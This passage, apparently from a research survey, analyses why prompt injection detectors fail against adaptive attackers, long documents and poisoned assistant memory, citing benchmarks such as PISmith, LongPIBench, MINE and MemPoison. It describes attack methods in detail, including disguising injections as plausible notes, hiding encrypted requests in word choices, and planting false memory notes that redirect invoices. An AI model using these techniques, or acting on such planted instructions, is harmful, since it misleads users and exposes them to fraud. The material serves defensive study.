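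The remaining two defences, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on a hidden test. Nasr and colleagues beat DataSentinel by training an attacker to describe its own task as a version of the user's. The detection model still repeated its secret key, so the attack went undetected. The assistant then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags the text if the agent takes the same actions again. Search-based attacks beat it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. The informed attacks contained instructions that applied only to the user's real request. Any check that puts the model in an artificial situation has this weakness, because attackers can write instructions that do nothing in that situation.

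### Why a lower threshold doesn't solve it

Many of the texts that beat the detectors weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such texts, especially out of context, without many more false alarms. Office notes often tell people to do one thing before another, so a threshold low enough to catch forged notes of this kind would also flag many real ones.

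Meta faced the same trade-off when it dropped Prompt Guard's broad label for injected instructions. An injected instruction written as a polite, plausible note now counts as benign. Adding a second detector doesn't help much if both learned to detect the same kind of wording. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got through even when several detectors were combined.

They concede that detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them a "useful—but limited" part of a defence. How much this helps depends on the model the detector protects. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had GPT-5 write and refine attacks on agents that had no separate filter. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, commands that claimed special authority often worked on the first try.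 GPT-5 mostly ignored such commands, and the attacks that did work on it fitted in with the user's task. The blunt commands that a detector catches most easily are therefore increasingly ones that a strong model would have ignored anyway, and the attacks that still work look the most like ordinary text.

The same study suggests filters that detect gibberish will matter less. An automated search that surrounds a command with nonsensical tokens succeeded 24% of the time on Qwen3-4B, while fluent attacks succeeded 45% of the time and took less computation to find.

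Some filters hold up much better against adaptive attackers, as Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions did in the bounty programmes that Cunningham and colleagues describe. These classifiers look for answers on a few forbidden subjects, which stay recognisable however the user phrases the request. Injected instructions are harder to recognise because they can ask for something as ordinary as an email, which is harmful only in some circumstances.

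### Attackers trained by machine

Nasr and colleagues' search program had access to each detector's confidence score. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with access only to the assistant's replies. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter language model to write injected instructions that make an assistant advertise a product, pass on a phishing link or pretend to be broken.

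When an attacker is trained against a good defence, nearly all its early attempts fail, so it has few successes to learn from. While successes are rare, PISmith encourages varied attempts and gives each success extra weight. If one attempt in 15 succeeds, that success counts about 4.5 times as much as usual. The extra weight disappears once half the attempts succeed. Training took 15,000 queries on 100 example tasks from one dataset, and the trained attacker also worked on 12 other datasets.

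The table gives averages over all 13. The assistant was Qwen3-4B, which is easy to fool, and the fixed attack combines several well-known tricks.

| Defence | Score on user's task, no attack | Fixed attack | PISmith, one try | PISmith, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| Prompt Guard (2024) | 0.66 | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 52% | 63% |
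| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 49% | 71% |

DataSentinel seems to resist attacks fairly well, but partly by blocking harmless documents. On questions about research papers, PISmith's single attempts succeeded only 3% of the time with DataSentinel, but the assistant's score fell from 0.28 to 0.04, so a reviewer could hardly use it. With PIGuard, the score stayed at 0.28, and PISmith succeeded 83% of the time.

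In 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that people were still better attackers than programs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models, which learned at the same time. On scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants had. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist injections. A filter's developer could use a similar attacker, though this work wasn't a test of filters.

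Many evaluations of detectors still use fixed attacks. Shire and Kim, for example, state that their attacker gets no feedback and doesn't adapt, and leave adaptive attacks for later work. A fixed test can expose a bad detector, since one that misses familiar attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones, but passing the test doesn't show that a detector is good. Adaptive tests can mislead too, because each attacker relies on certain techniques. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an attacker meant to cover many different techniques, argues that leaving one out can make a defence look stronger than it is, however well the attacker adapts the others.

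### A limit on filters weaker than the model

Some of these failures might go away with better training data. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no amount of training would be enough. Their main theorem concerns filters that inspect prompts, and it rests on four assumptions:

- Harmless prompts vary a great deal.
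- The filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's weights or internal computations, though its developers may query the model while training it.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing to solve, with no way to speed this up by splitting the work among many machines.

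Their puzzle asks for the value of

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The only known way to compute this without the primes is to square r over and over, t times. Take n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. Squaring five times gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can multiply 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, replace the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with its remainder after division by 20, which is 12, and compute 2¹² mod 33 = 4 directly. That saves little here, but with a billion squarings it saves nearly all the work.

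An attacker can encrypt a harmful request with a key that can only be found by solving a puzzle, then hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary text. This is possible because writing involves many arbitrary choices, such as whether to use "big" or "large". The attacker makes these choices according to the encrypted data instead of at random. Encrypted data looks random, so the result looks like a harmless prompt. The model recovers the data from the word choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell these attacks from harmless prompts. If it flags 1% of harmless prompts, it would catch only about 1% of the attacks.

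The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any current assistant is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles in what it reads, but they reply that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum in 2016. The tests with encodings and languages already suggest that today's filters may miss what only the model has the capacity to work out, and the theorem mostly confirms this in an extreme form.

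The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as strong as the model, because that filter could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues prove further results for stronger filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. They also ask why anyone with an equally strong, trustworthy filter would keep an untrusted model. That is a good question if the model may be malicious, but it has less force for prompt injection, where the model is only being tricked. Running the same model a second time as a judge can help. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one, yet follow the same injection while carrying out a task. But running the model twice costs more, and an attacker may be able to fool the judge too.

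The theorem also doesn't cover probes on the model's own activations, because it assumes the filter can't see inside the model. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for filters that read the model's answers. This limit holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it applies only where the harm in an answer is too hard to recognise, as it might be in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

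### How realistic are these attackers?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. Real attackers often face tighter limits. For example, an author who plants an instruction in a conference paper gets one try, sees no scores and has their name on the paper.

The limit on tries is weaker than it looks, because attackers can practise on systems other than the reviewer. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are available to download, and anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant. The median in the detector tests with Gemini was a few dozen attempts, which might take a person an afternoon. But the practice system has to resemble the real target. When Hofer and colleagues tried gibberish attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5,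 fewer than 2% succeeded.

Attackers can also succeed without seeing scores. PISmith had no access to them and beat Prompt Guard 89% of the time on the first try. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without testing it, did about as well as the human contestants in the competition. GPT-5.5 was more effective when it could query the target.

That competition gives the best evidence on how often a single attempt works. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it also left no trace in the agent's reply to the user. The contest tested the models' own resistance, so a filter might have stopped some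 of these attacks. Because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Even so, low attack success rates don't make the strongest models safe. Successes against every model, including Opus 4.5, kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but someone who sends varied emails to thousands of inboxes, unlike the paper's author, gets many tries without needing feedback. Attacks that beat a strong model can also be reused against other models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those taken from the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

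Hofer and colleagues found a similar pattern with automated attacks. Their best attack succeeded in about 5% of trials on GPT-5, but it worked at least once in 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

Some attackers must get their text retrieved before it reaches any filter, because an assistant that searches a large collection reads only the few documents that best match the question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary planted text never came up for natural questions in 11 standard collections. Adding a short string of tokens, chosen by an automated search for as little as $0.21 per question, got it retrieved almost every time, though the attacker still has to guess what the user will ask. Retrieval isn't needed when the user uploads the document directly, as a reviewer might do with a submitted paper.

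The risk of exposure is the strongest part of the objection, at least for authors and account holders. A conference keeps the papers it receives and can scan them again with a better detector, and an AI company can investigate an account that keeps setting off its filter. Attackers who use anonymous emails or web pages face less risk. A plausible note also gives the person who finds it less reason to be suspicious.

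Surveys of real attacks mostly find crude ones, which detectors catch well. But researchers usually find these attacks by searching for known phrases or hidden text, which would miss a plausible note in plain view, so nobody knows how common more careful attacks are. More realistic tests have begun. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers of the public competition have held five more rounds this year, and a three-week bug bounty now invites people to attack agent software that companies actually use.

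## Why long documents defeat detectors built for short prompts

Even a crude instruction can get past a detector if the document around it is long enough. Most detectors were trained on short texts, and most published error rates come from tests on texts of a few hundred tokens at most. The reviewer's paper has 20,000 tokens. A filter can score the whole paper at once, but then the planted sentence barely affects the score. It can instead score the paper in segments, but every segment adds another chance of a false alarm.

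### One sentence among 20,000 tokens

Suppose a detector gives every token a score and averages the scores. Harmless tokens score 0.1, and tokens in an injected instruction score 0.9. A 60-token message that contains a 30-token instruction then scores 0.5. In the reviewer's paper, the same 30 tokens raise the average only from 0.1 to 0.1012, an effect called dilution. That increase is probably much smaller than the ordinary difference between two harmless papers.

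*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution in very long inputs. The probes read Gemini's activations to detect users who want help with hacking. A probe that averaged over the whole input missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. The harmless long prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks were made by a similar process.

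In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effect of dilution from other effects of length. They hid harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guardrails, which are filters for harmful content. The share of harmful texts caught fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. When inputs of the same lengths contained only the harmful text, repeated, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore seems to cause most of the loss. In the six guardrails they examined closely, attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the amount of harmless text grew.

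Guardrails look for harmful content rather than injected instructions, but harmless surrounding text can also mislead injection detectors, and at much shorter lengths. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, put the same instructions into ordinary documents and into meaningless padding of equal length. At 600 characters, Protect AI's detector gave them an average score of 0.600 in the padding and 0.007 in the documents. Length can't explain that difference, so the detector apparently reacts to the overall impression of a text, and a coherent document seems harmless. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero everywhere, probably because their wording was innocent. Since 600 characters is only about 150 tokens, a 512-token segment is easily long enough to hide an instruction this way.

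### The cost of cutting

Many detectors can't process a whole paper anyway. Liu tested 15 injection detectors on everyday material and lists the input limits of 14 released models. Ten accept 512 tokens, one accepts 1,024, and three accept 2,048. Following the models' documentation, Liu cut off the excess for ten of the 14 and split long inputs for the other four. A detector that stops after 512 tokens processes less than 3% of the reviewer's paper and misses a sentence in the middle. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) gives an extreme example from a different kind of filter, which checks whether an answer agrees with its source. The question and answer came after the source, so a 256-token limit removed them from every input of more than 1,000 tokens.

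Splitting the paper into 40 segments of 512 tokens lets the detector read all of it. The filter then normally flags the paper if the detector flags any segment. Let f be the false positive rate for one segment and n the number of segments. A harmless segment passes with probability 1 − f. If the segments are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the filter wrongly flags the document with probability

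F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 40, F is 33%. A detector that wrongly flags one segment in a hundred would wrongly flag a third of all papers, and when attacks are rare, nearly all its alarms would be false. Solving for f gives the rate that each segment has to meet:

f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

To flag no more than 1% of harmless papers, the detector can flag only about 0.025% of harmless segments, or one in 4,000. Meeting that rate usually means raising the threshold and missing more attacks. For example, the larger version of PromptShield caught 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% but 65% at 0.1%, which is still about four times the rate required here.

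Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) give the same two formulas in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* and measure the effect. Their small detector, DeFuse, looks for one family of injected instructions. It scores overlapping windows of 15 words and uses the highest as the document's score. At a fixed threshold, it wrongly flagged 6% of 20-word texts, 31% of 100-word texts, 86% of 500-word texts and every 2,000-word text.

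The threshold was the main problem. DeFuse still ranked attacked documents above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 at 2,000 words. With a threshold just high enough to pass all 500 harmless documents of that length, it caught 97% of attacks. A filter can therefore use a higher threshold for longer documents. The higher threshold worked well here partly because the test attacks came from the same generator as the training examples. Szczepaniak and colleagues warn that DeFuse isn't hardened against adaptive attackers.

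A threshold chosen on short documents can fail badly on long ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a detector's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless office emails. At that threshold, the detector flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of US government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. When they cut all the documents to 100 words and set the threshold the same way, it flagged between 4% and 9% of each type of document.

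### Segments are not independent

Real documents don't follow the formula because neighbouring segments share an author, subject and formatting. DeFuse's windows also share most of their words. If those windows were independent, its error rate on 20-word texts would imply rates of about 45% at 100 words and 96% at 500. The measured rates, 31% and 86%, were lower because many false alarms came in clusters.

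When false positives cluster, the filter flags fewer documents, but the errors fall mostly on certain authors. Suppose one paper in ten is about AI security, and the detector flags 10% of the segments in those papers and none in the others. The average rate is still 1% per segment. The filter would wrongly flag about 10% of all papers, compared with 33% without clustering, but that 10% would include nearly every paper about AI security.

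Cutting can also split an instruction between two segments, so that neither contains the whole request. If the reviewer's sentence is equally likely to start anywhere, this happens about 6% of the time. Overlapping the segments by 64 tokens would keep any sentence of that length intact in at least one segment and raise the number of segments only from 40 to 45. But overlap can't help with an instruction spread over several pages. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that a filter of this kind may never find enough evidence in any one segment, even though the model receives the whole text.

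### Finding a middle way

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the averaging probe missed almost every long attack. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens, missed none but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1% of harmless short ones. The probe they chose averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training a more conventional probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

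So a detector can handle long inputs, at least when it looks for a specific subject and can read the model's activations. But the same probe can still be fooled, and it missed 42% of short attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Chen and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy just by splitting the input into segments. They gave six guardrails segments of 64 to 512 words, depending on the length of the input. On the longest inputs, the average F1 score rose from 40 to 79 out of 100. The main test probably understates how many false alarms ordinary documents would cause, because the researchers had already removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a group of guardrails flagged. Splitting also helped when the surrounding text was real conversations, code or Chinese, though it helped less with code.

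### LongPIBench

These studies mostly concern harmful content or a single detector. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine injection detectors on long documents. Its benchmark has four tasks: reviewing a paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. Each task has 100 synthetic documents, which GPT-5 wrote section by section, and a set of real ones. The real papers are 100 rejected submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference, and the real emails come from Enron.

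In each case the attacker wants a plausible outcome, such as a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for a paper or approval for a code change. In the tests of defences, the attacker presents the injected instruction as coming from someone in authority, such as the conference's organisers.

The table shows seven of the detectors on two kinds of real document.

| Detector | Harmless papers flagged | Attacks missed in papers | Harmless email threads flagged | Attacks missed in email threads |
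|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% | 85% | 7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 68% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 53% | 9% | 31% | 50% |
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 2% | 56% | 0% | 100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 42% | 0% | 67% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The other two detectors were also useless, because one flagged every harmless document and the other missed every attack. Results on the synthetic documents were similar. PIShield came closest to being useful. It flagged no harmless documents, and in code reviews it missed only 13% of attacks in the synthetic set and 18% in the real one.

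On short texts, DataSentinel had flagged at most 1% of harmless inputs, and PIShield had missed 1.4% of attacks on average. Liu and Jia helped develop DataSentinel, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The false alarms probably occur because DataSentinel's detection model fails to repeat its secret key after thousands of tokens of any text.

Prompt Guard 2's result is harder to explain, because length alone doesn't seem to account for it. If the filter had split each paper into 40 independent segments, a false positive rate of 2.8% per segment would flag 68% of papers. But the detector flagged only 0.1% of the ordinary passages in Liu's test, and at that rate it would flag about 4% of papers. Anyone considering this detector should test it on their own documents.

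Liu and colleagues also split documents into segments of different sizes and flagged a document if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments let most detectors catch more attacks, as expected with less dilution, but also produced many more false alarms. No detector achieved a good balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms at any segment size.

### The same attack in a longer paper

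Comparing short and long benchmarks can mislead because their tasks and attacks usually differ too. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the paper, attack and model the same and varied only how much of the paper they included: the abstract alone, the abstract with two random sections, or the full paper.

This test covered defences that try to stop an attack, not detectors that only report it. They included PromptLocate, which finds and deletes the injected passage, and MetaSecAlign 8B, a small model that Meta trained to resist injected instructions. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

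| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper, in the length test | 98% | 45% | 78% |
| Full paper, in the main test | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The two rows for the full paper should agree more closely than they do. The figures in the length test are identical to the averages over all four tasks in the main test, so they probably aren't for papers alone. The last row is for papers alone, and it suggests that length has a larger effect than the published comparison shows. On short benchmarks, both defences kept attack success at or below 1%.

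With no defence, the attack already worked 92% of the time in an abstract, so the extra harmless text mainly weakened the defences. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know why. Possible causes include dilution and the position of the instruction. In code reviews, attacks at the end of the document succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 53% at the beginning.

The system runs PromptLocate only on documents that DataSentinel flags, but DataSentinel flagged every harmless paper. PromptLocate would therefore search all of them for text to delete.

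The benchmark's tests of defences are limited to one main attack and one small model. Liu and colleagues name the model as Llama 3.1 8B, but the success rates without a defence match their earlier results for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. With 100 documents per task, the margin of error on a single figure can be almost ten percentage points. The tests also cover one document at a time, not an agent that reads several and then acts. But the attack isn't only a problem for small models, since its success rate on GPT-5.6 with no filter averaged 61% across the four tasks, compared with a rate of 8% when there was no attack.

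PISanitizer did much better in its own tests on long documents, perhaps because scoring individual tokens avoids some of the dilution. But those tests used different attacks, and *LongPIBench* doesn't include PISanitizer.

### Keeping what is relevant

A filter can also select passages by relevance instead of judging whether each one is an attack. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, November 2026) proposes keeping only the passages that help answer the user's question. If the user asks who designed a building, the filter should drop an instruction to write a shoe advertisement because it is irrelevant. The method needs no examples of attacks. It also keeps a fixed number of passages, so the model doesn't read more text when the document is longer.

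MINE splits the text into passages of about a sentence and represents each passage and the question as an embedding. It then looks for the set of passages with the highest value of

−½ log(1 − s²) − α · V

Here s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages. V measures how widely the passages spread around that average, and α, normally 0.4, sets the penalty for spread. A set with s = 0.8 and V = 0.3 has a value of 0.51 − 0.12 = 0.39. Adding an unrelated passage might lower s to 0.75 and raise V to 0.4. The value would then fall to 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25, so the passage is left out.

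There are too many possible sets of passages to try them all, so MINE gives each passage a weight, adjusts the weights in 20 small steps, and keeps the passages with the highest weights (5 for short texts, 40 for long ones). The penalty for spread reduces successful attacks. On Llama 3.1 70B, keeping the five passages most similar to the question let 7.6% of attacks succeed, compared with 0.6% for MINE.

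To test the effect of length, Phan and colleagues made a long version of each of 694 short examples. They kept the question and the sentence that answers it, and had GPT-5.4-mini expand the text on either side without revealing the answer. The short texts typically have 100 to 300 words, and the long ones average 4,032. The table shows average attack success across five fixed types of attack.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 70B, short | Llama 3.1 70B, long | Qwen3 30B, short | Qwen3 30B, long |
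|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% | 76% | 73% |
| Warning before the text | 43% | 81% | 71% | 71% |
| RAGDefender, which filters out suspicious groups of passages | 52% | 81% | 69% | 66% |
| Repeating the question after the text | 29% | 25% | 33% | 28% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Phan and colleagues suggest that longer texts dilute warnings. That fits the results for Llama 3.1 70B, but the warning made little difference to Qwen at either length and failed almost completely at both on a third, smaller model. Repeating the question worked slightly better in long texts on all three models, perhaps because the question then always sits right next to the answer. So length doesn't weaken every defence, and its effect depends on the model.

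MINE also preserved most of the useful text. Under attack, Llama answered 92% of questions correctly with the short texts and 89% with the long ones. With no attack, MINE reduced accuracy on the short texts by only 0.3 percentage points.

### When the planted text is on topic

Relevance is a poor test when the attacker writes about the same subject as the document. Phan and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew exactly how MINE works and planted two passages on the document's topic. Attacks on Llama 3.1 70B then succeeded 4.8% of the time in short texts and 23.2% in long ones. Accuracy was 85% for short texts and 65% for long ones. One possible reason is that MINE keeps 40 passages from a long text instead of five, so a planted passage doesn't have to rank as high. MINE still did much better than no defence, which let 99% of the attacks in long texts succeed.

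Some attacks are on topic without special effort. Most of the hidden additions that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in real résumés were extra skills and invented experience. If a recruiter asks whether a candidate has five years of experience, a passage describing an invented job is among the most relevant in the file.

The sentence planted in the paper under review is another example. It asks for a favourable report, which is closely related to the reviewer's request for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Her request also can't be answered from a few passages. MINE's setting for long texts would keep 40 passages of roughly a sentence each, while a paper of 15,000 words has several hundred sentences. The assistant would review only a small part of the paper, with the sentences in order of relevance instead of their original order.

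Phan and colleagues tested MINE on factual questions and on tool calls by agents, where it needed different settings and kept the text in its original order. They acknowledge that it assumes well-formed prose. In code and tables, where sentence endings are rare, a single passage can contain both the injected instruction and the information the user needs.

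## Why accumulated context is harder to filter than a single prompt

Unlike a long document, which arrives all at once, accumulated context builds up over weeks. A filter usually has to pass or block each piece when it arrives, before anyone knows what the user will ask for later.

Assistants carry context forward in two ways. During a conversation, the earlier turns stay in the context window. Across conversations, a memory system saves notes and adds the ones that seem relevant to each new request. Researchers call planting a false note in this memory "memory poisoning".

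Suppose a self-employed designer lets an assistant handle her email. In the first session, she asks it to summarize a message from a printing firm she has never dealt with. The message mentions in passing that designers on the project copy their invoices to an accounts address, and the assistant saves a note that she copies her invoices there. Two weeks later, she asks for a checklist for finishing projects. The assistant uses the note and saves a checklist that includes the address. In a third session, a month after the first, she asks it to invoice a client, and it also sends a copy to a stranger at that address. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on invoices.

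### Harmless parts that combine

A filter that checks files one at a time can't find an attack that appears only when the files are combined. Fifty files make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If each file has 1,000 tokens, checking every pair means processing 2.45 million tokens, and this could still miss an attack split across three files.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested this on ten models with 1,227 cases of three types. In the first type, a single note contains the whole lie, such as a false address for the server that runs a company's software. In the second, the lie is split across several plausible notes. For example, one note says that the company has two servers, another says that the newer one is faster, and a third gives its address. In the third type, the note has no effect until a particular occasion, such as the monthly financial report. The table shows how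 often the assistant gave the attacker's answer.

| Defence | Single note | Split across notes | Dormant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Favouring reliable sources when retrieving | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
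| Three defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented 89% of the single-note attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones. Checking notes individually is therefore still useful, but less effective when an attack is split across notes or delayed.

A split attack works only if the assistant retrieves all the parts together. With defences at the saving stage, 38.6% of the split attacks got into memory but failed because the assistant didn't retrieve every part. When it did retrieve every part, 83.6% of the attacks worked. Losing one part is enough to break a split attack, which probably explains why favouring reliable sources helped so much against these attacks and so little against the others.

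Gao and colleagues also checked whether the parts really depend on one another. They removed notes from what the assistant retrieved and measured how much its answer changed:

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Δᵢ is the change from removing note i, and Δᵢⱼ is the change from removing notes i and j together. If the attack needs both notes, removing either one stops it. Removing note i, note j, or both might then change the answer by the same 0.5, which makes Ω 0.5. If the notes had separate effects, Ω would be 0. Ω averaged 0.176 for split attacks, which suggests that the notes' effects do depend on each other, but only partly.

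### Notes that take effect later

A planted note about the monthly report has no effect until someone asks for the report. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) traced such notes from the source document to the later conversation. They inserted one reusable attack template into news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, creating 700 pairs that each matched a document with a false memory about the user. Six AI assistants then processed the documents.

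When the assistants managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false preferences and beliefs 64% of the time, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.5 saved them 99.8% of the time, the highest. Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of false notes about actions, such as where to upload files, while the other five assistants saved 67% to 97%.

In new conversations on a related subject, the memory system retrieved the false note at least 90% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% on unrelated subjects. Once a related note about actions was in the context window, the assistants acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate but still acted on the note 60% of the time, so its resistance came mostly from refusing to save it. Across saving, retrieval and use, the attack changed what an assistant said in 41% to 74% of related conversations, and what it did in 3% to 66% of related tasks.

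Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22. These results show that the products were vulnerable, but they aren't estimates of a typical success rate, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the attacker added text to one tool result in the first session and then did nothing more. The table shows how often this achieved the attacker's goal in at least one later session, for an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems. For the optimised attack, another model had repeatedly revised the text to suit each memory system.

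| Memory system | What it mainly stores | Ordinary attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | Layered memory, part of it always in context | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 14.5% | 39.8% |

More accumulated context can also hinder the attacker. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the false note was one of many, and the agent retrieved it less often in every memory system. With Letta, adding this history cut retrieval from 56% of later sessions to 8%, and the attack never took effect. With Memora, the attack still took effect in 45% of runs, because the runs were long enough that a chance of about 5% per session was often sufficient.

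### How a stranger's sentence becomes the user's

An email in the context window at least shows who sent it, but a memory system may reduce it to a one-line note about the user. In the designer's case, "the printing firm says designers copy their invoices to this address" becomes "the user copies her invoices to this address", and someone reading the note can't tell that the printing firm was its only source.

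Rewriting sometimes destroys the attack too. Four of the five systems that Yang and colleagues tested kept an ordinary attack in some form about 98% of the time. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts, kept the attack 61% of the time, perhaps because the extraction dropped some details.

If the agent acts on a false note, the record of that session may also go into memory as a new note. With A-MEM and the optimised attack, 63% of the sessions that retrieved any false material retrieved at least one of these later notes. The benchmark leaves retrieved notes out of what it saves, so the later notes came from what the agent had written and done. Deleting the original note, like the one from the designer's first session, would leave the later ones in place.

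Pulipaka and colleagues gave the assistant a record of the source by wrapping outside documents in markers, and told it never to form memories from the marked text. GPT-5.5 then saved 4.6% of the false preferences, down from 99.8%, and Kimi K2.6 saved 4.8%, down from 95%. But GPT-5.4 still saved 70% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 79%.

Optimised warnings without markers worked on all six models at first, cutting the rate to 6.2% for Kimi and to about 1% or less for the others. But an attacker who could run the attack search against the defended prompt raised Kimi's rate to 64.6%. When the warnings had markers, the same kind of attacker did no better against Kimi than before.

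### Buttons that write to memory

Companies already try to plant notes in assistants' memory to promote themselves. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Companies can generate the buttons with free tools. In 60 days of links found in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers counted 50 of these promotional prompts from 31 real businesses, in fields including health, finance, law and security.

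The report counts attempts and says their success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour that people had reported earlier.

These links put a prompt written by the company in the box where the user types, so the software would normally label it as the user's own request before the assistant receives it. Markers around outside documents wouldn't help. A filter would have to take into account that the text came from a link, or at least show the user the full prompt and ask before saving anything.

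### When a good note is also an instruction

A detector that looks for instructions in documents can rely on most harmless passages containing none addressed to the assistant. This doesn't hold for memory, because users want an assistant to remember instructions such as "Always reply formally." A filter that banned instructions would delete that entry but still let through a false statement of fact.

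In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote 16 attacks on an office assistant in two versions, one phrased as orders and the other as false statements or polite requests. PromptArmor, running on a small GPT model, detected 85% of the orders but only 6% of the statements and requests. DataFilter detected neither. Across five memory agents and four models, about 98% of the statements and requests got into memory, and about 60% changed what the agent did later.

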